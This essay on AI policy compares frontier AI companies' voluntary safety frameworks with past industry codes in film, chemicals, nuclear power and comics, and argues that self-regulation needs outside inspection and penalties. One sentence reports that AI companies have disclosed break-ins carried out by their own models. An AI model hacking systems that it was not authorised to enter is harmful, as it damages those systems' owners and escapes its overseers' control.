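Studios made and sold films in 1955 much as they had in 1935, and the Code went twenty-six years without a large revision. Amodei points out that four years ago AI models struggled to write one sensible line of code, and they now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. Thresholds based on particular abilities can't last long at that speed, so the frameworks will keep changing even if the companies are sincere. Each revision also gives a company a chance to drop a burdensome promise, and readers may struggle to tell whether the company has weakened its framework or only updated it.

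Slow legislation, by contrast, gives a company's staff and critics a reason to defend its safety framework, which may be the only rule that covers a new danger until governments catch up. Amodei worries that governments' first steps in 2026 were at least a year behind the technology. In 2025 he supported disclosure laws instead of stricter ones because nobody yet knew which stricter rules would work.

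Eight studios dominated American film, and not many more companies build frontier models, but one AI company can do far more damage alone than a studio could. A studio that released a shocking film embarrassed its competitors, whereas a developer that wrongly judged a model safe could harm everyone. Trout connects this to the "unilateralist's curse": the more people are free to act on their own judgment, the more likely it is that one of them makes a harmful mistake, even if they all mean well. If each of five developers independently has a 5% chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 23%. With twelve developers, it is 46%.

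Hollywood's association also included nearly every large supplier of films to American theatres. No American association can discipline Chinese laboratories, whose models compete with American ones much more directly than foreign films did with Hollywood's. This makes the AI commitments more fragile than the Code.

### The unsettled law

The studios wrote the Code to keep public censors away, and free-speech law helped to end it by weakening those censors. AI companies, by contrast, face a growing body of law, so in this respect their commitments should last longer, although a commitment that a state enforces is no longer fully voluntary.

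The law has already moved quickly. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argued that no institution could compel a frontier lab to modify, delay or withdraw a model. Two months later, the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

Free-speech law may help AI companies too. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and similar content. A developer could make the same argument against a law requiring it to publish its safety reasoning. Courts have barely begun to decide whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, ruling early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If higher courts took a broader view of speech, the legal pressure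 supporting AI commitments could weaken, much as it did for the Code.

### The Code as censorship

The Code was censorship. It kept interracial couples, gay characters and, for years, most criticism of Nazi Germany off the screen. Americans were better off when it ended, so its long life was not an achievement.

This objection is right about the Code, and it applies to AI as well. A bad safety rule that lasts thirty years is worse than one that lasts three. But the history still shows how an industry can enforce its rules, whether or not the rules are good. Economists study how price-fixing cartels catch members who cheat, though few want the cartels to succeed. Studios ignored the SRC's advice but obeyed the PCA because of what a refusal cost them, not because the rules had become wiser. The association could instead have refused its seal to any film printed on nitrate stock, which burns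 violently and which studios used until about 1950, and theatres could have enforced that sensible rule in the same way.

The method of enforcement and the content of the rules are partly connected. One private office decided what most of the country could see and explained its decisions in confidential letters. This made the Code efficient, but it gave the people shut out by the rules no chance to respond. A similar office for AI could make the same kind of mistake, especially if it were accountable only to the companies.

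The Code's supporters thought they were preventing real harm, and they had research to cite, so it is not enough to say that AI rules deal with real harm and the Code did not. In 1933 a series of studies paid for by the Payne Fund, a private foundation, appeared to show that films disturbed children's sleep and taught some of them about crime. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Decades later the researcher Carol Tilley went through his papers and found that he had distorted his evidence.

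The evidence for AI's dangers is better than the evidence was for film's, at least for hacking, because companies have disclosed break-ins by their own models. The evidence on biological weapons is less settled. Even after a large randomised trial, Anthropic lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. This uncertainty is a good reason to let outsiders check the evidence behind a rule as well as the company's compliance with it.

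Consent is a clearer difference. People chose to see *The Moon Is Blue*, but the victims of an epidemic or a cyberattack do not choose to be harmed. The censorship objection is therefore much weaker against a rule about securing a model's weights than it was against the Code. It still has some force when a safeguard limits what people can read. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will also block some from biologists with good reasons to ask, and a company could widen the filter without telling anyone.

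### Chemical plants

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-measured test of a code without penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public came to distrust the whole industry. Its trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, and each company assessed its own progress once a year. A board member quoted in King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled nobody for this when the paper was published.

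King and Lenox had unusually good data, because federal law makes large plants report their releases of listed toxic chemicals whether or not their owners belong to the programme. They studied 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared a plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

The programme's members were dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business. They also improved no faster, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. Meanwhile, emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could have pointed to real progress even if the programme had contributed nothing to it.

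Companies chose whether to join the programme, which makes it harder to interpret comparisons between members and non-members. If companies with stubborn pollution problems joined to get help, they would improve slowly whatever the programme did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking at a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but would not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. An early version of their study found no average benefit from membership, and their final estimate was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants.

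These results cover the programme before it required outside certification. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender who said the association had since replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear power industry is the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls the industry's transformation a surprising success for self-regulation. His title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at one plant would hurt them all.

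INPO relies heavily on embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session in which chief executives see a ranking of the best and worst performers. But INPO also has penalties behind it. A bad rating can raise a company's insurance premiums, and the industry's mutual insurer covers only INPO members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

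INPO gained some of this authority only over time. According to slides published by CSIS, some members challenged it in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then strengthened it. Hollywood's Code, too, lacked an effective enforcer for its first four years.

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, reports that between 2007 and 2014 the typical American reactor could supply about 91% of its maximum output. This figure measures reliability more directly than safety. Ellis also calls self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

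The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common when a whole industry adopts a code at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which must account for some of the improvement.

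### Comic books

The Comics Code followed Hollywood's pattern closely. Publishers adopted it in 1954, after Senate hearings on comics and delinquency, and set up an office to review every issue before printing. Many wholesalers refused comics without the office's seal. By common estimates, the number of titles fell from about 650 to 250 within two years, though television was also taking readers. Dell, the largest publisher, never joined, but it could still reach newsstands because parents and wholesalers trusted its Disney titles.

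In 1971, at the federal health department's request, Marvel published a story against drug abuse in three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man*. The Comics Code forbade the subject, so Marvel published the issues without the seal, and they sold well. The publishers' association soon allowed stories that condemned drugs. Specialist comic shops then gave publishers a way to reach readers without the seal. Marvel left the system in 2001, and the last publishers left in 2011, fifty-seven years after it began.

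| Code | Who inspected | Penalty for failing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Code, from 1934 | The studios' association | Exclusion from the best theatres | Strong for about twenty years, dropped in 1968 |
| Responsible Care, in its early form | Each company assessed itself | Expulsion, which the association did not use | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| INPO, from 1979 | INPO's staff, with help from other operators | Higher premiums, loss of insurance, or action by a public regulator | Still operating and usually judged a success |
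| Comics Code, from 1954 | The publishers' association | Refusal by wholesalers | Weak from the 1970s, abandoned by 2011 |

### What separates the successes

Shared blame does not explain the difference, because all four industries had it. The public judged chemical companies together, as it did studios. Shared liability was not enough either. Trout notes that from 1975 American nuclear operators had to help pay for one another's largest accidents, yet they built no effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island.

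Responsible Care had no inspection by anyone outside the company and no penalty that the association was willing to use. The other three codes had both, and all three changed what companies did. King and Lenox likewise suggest that a code may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". One of their examples is the film ratings board, which they describe as wholly independent of the film association. That overstates the board's independence, because the association helps to run it. Hollywood's experience suggests that an inspector can be fairly close to the industry and still be effective, as long as the inspected company doesn't control the decision.

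A public regulator seems to matter more for how long self-regulation keeps its force. The seals on films and comics depended on businesses refusing unsealed products, and the seals lost their power when companies found other ways to reach customers. INPO also has a government agency behind it, which a change in the market can't remove. This pattern fits all four cases, but it rests on only those four.

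Nuclear operators had two further advantages. Most sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so an operator that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a careless rival. There was also no demand for the accidents that safety rules were meant to prevent, whereas audiences were eager to see what the Production Code forbade. AI companies do compete for customers, and demand for what their safeguards block varies. Hardly any paying customers want help with a biological weapon, but many security specialists want a model that is very good at hacking. Limits on hacking are therefore likely to come under more commercial pressure than limits on biology.

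In the other industries, as in Hollywood, a code had little force until someone could penalize violations. In comics, too, a company profitably defied a rule and the association then rewrote it. The studios' ownership of theatres looks more unusual, but other arrangements had a similar effect. Comics publishers faced pressure from wholesalers they did not own, and nuclear operators put pressure on each other through an insurer they jointly owned. The court rulings that broke up the studios and freed films from censors seem specific to film, since the Comics Code faded without similar rulings.

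By these measures, the AI frameworks are closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. Companies mostly assess themselves, and no industry body can penalise them. Trout sees a possible beginning in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, but thinks it has a very long way to go. Trout proposes a law that would push developers into a mutual insurer for catastrophic risks, which could then set safety standards for all of them. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the research. The nuclear precedent supports the idea, but nuclear insurers could use a regulator's inspections and had only a small number of similar plants to insure.

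*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a company's assurances mean little without a trusted outside certifier, which self-regulation usually lacks. It leaves open whether an industry body with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could fill that role. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might become such a body.
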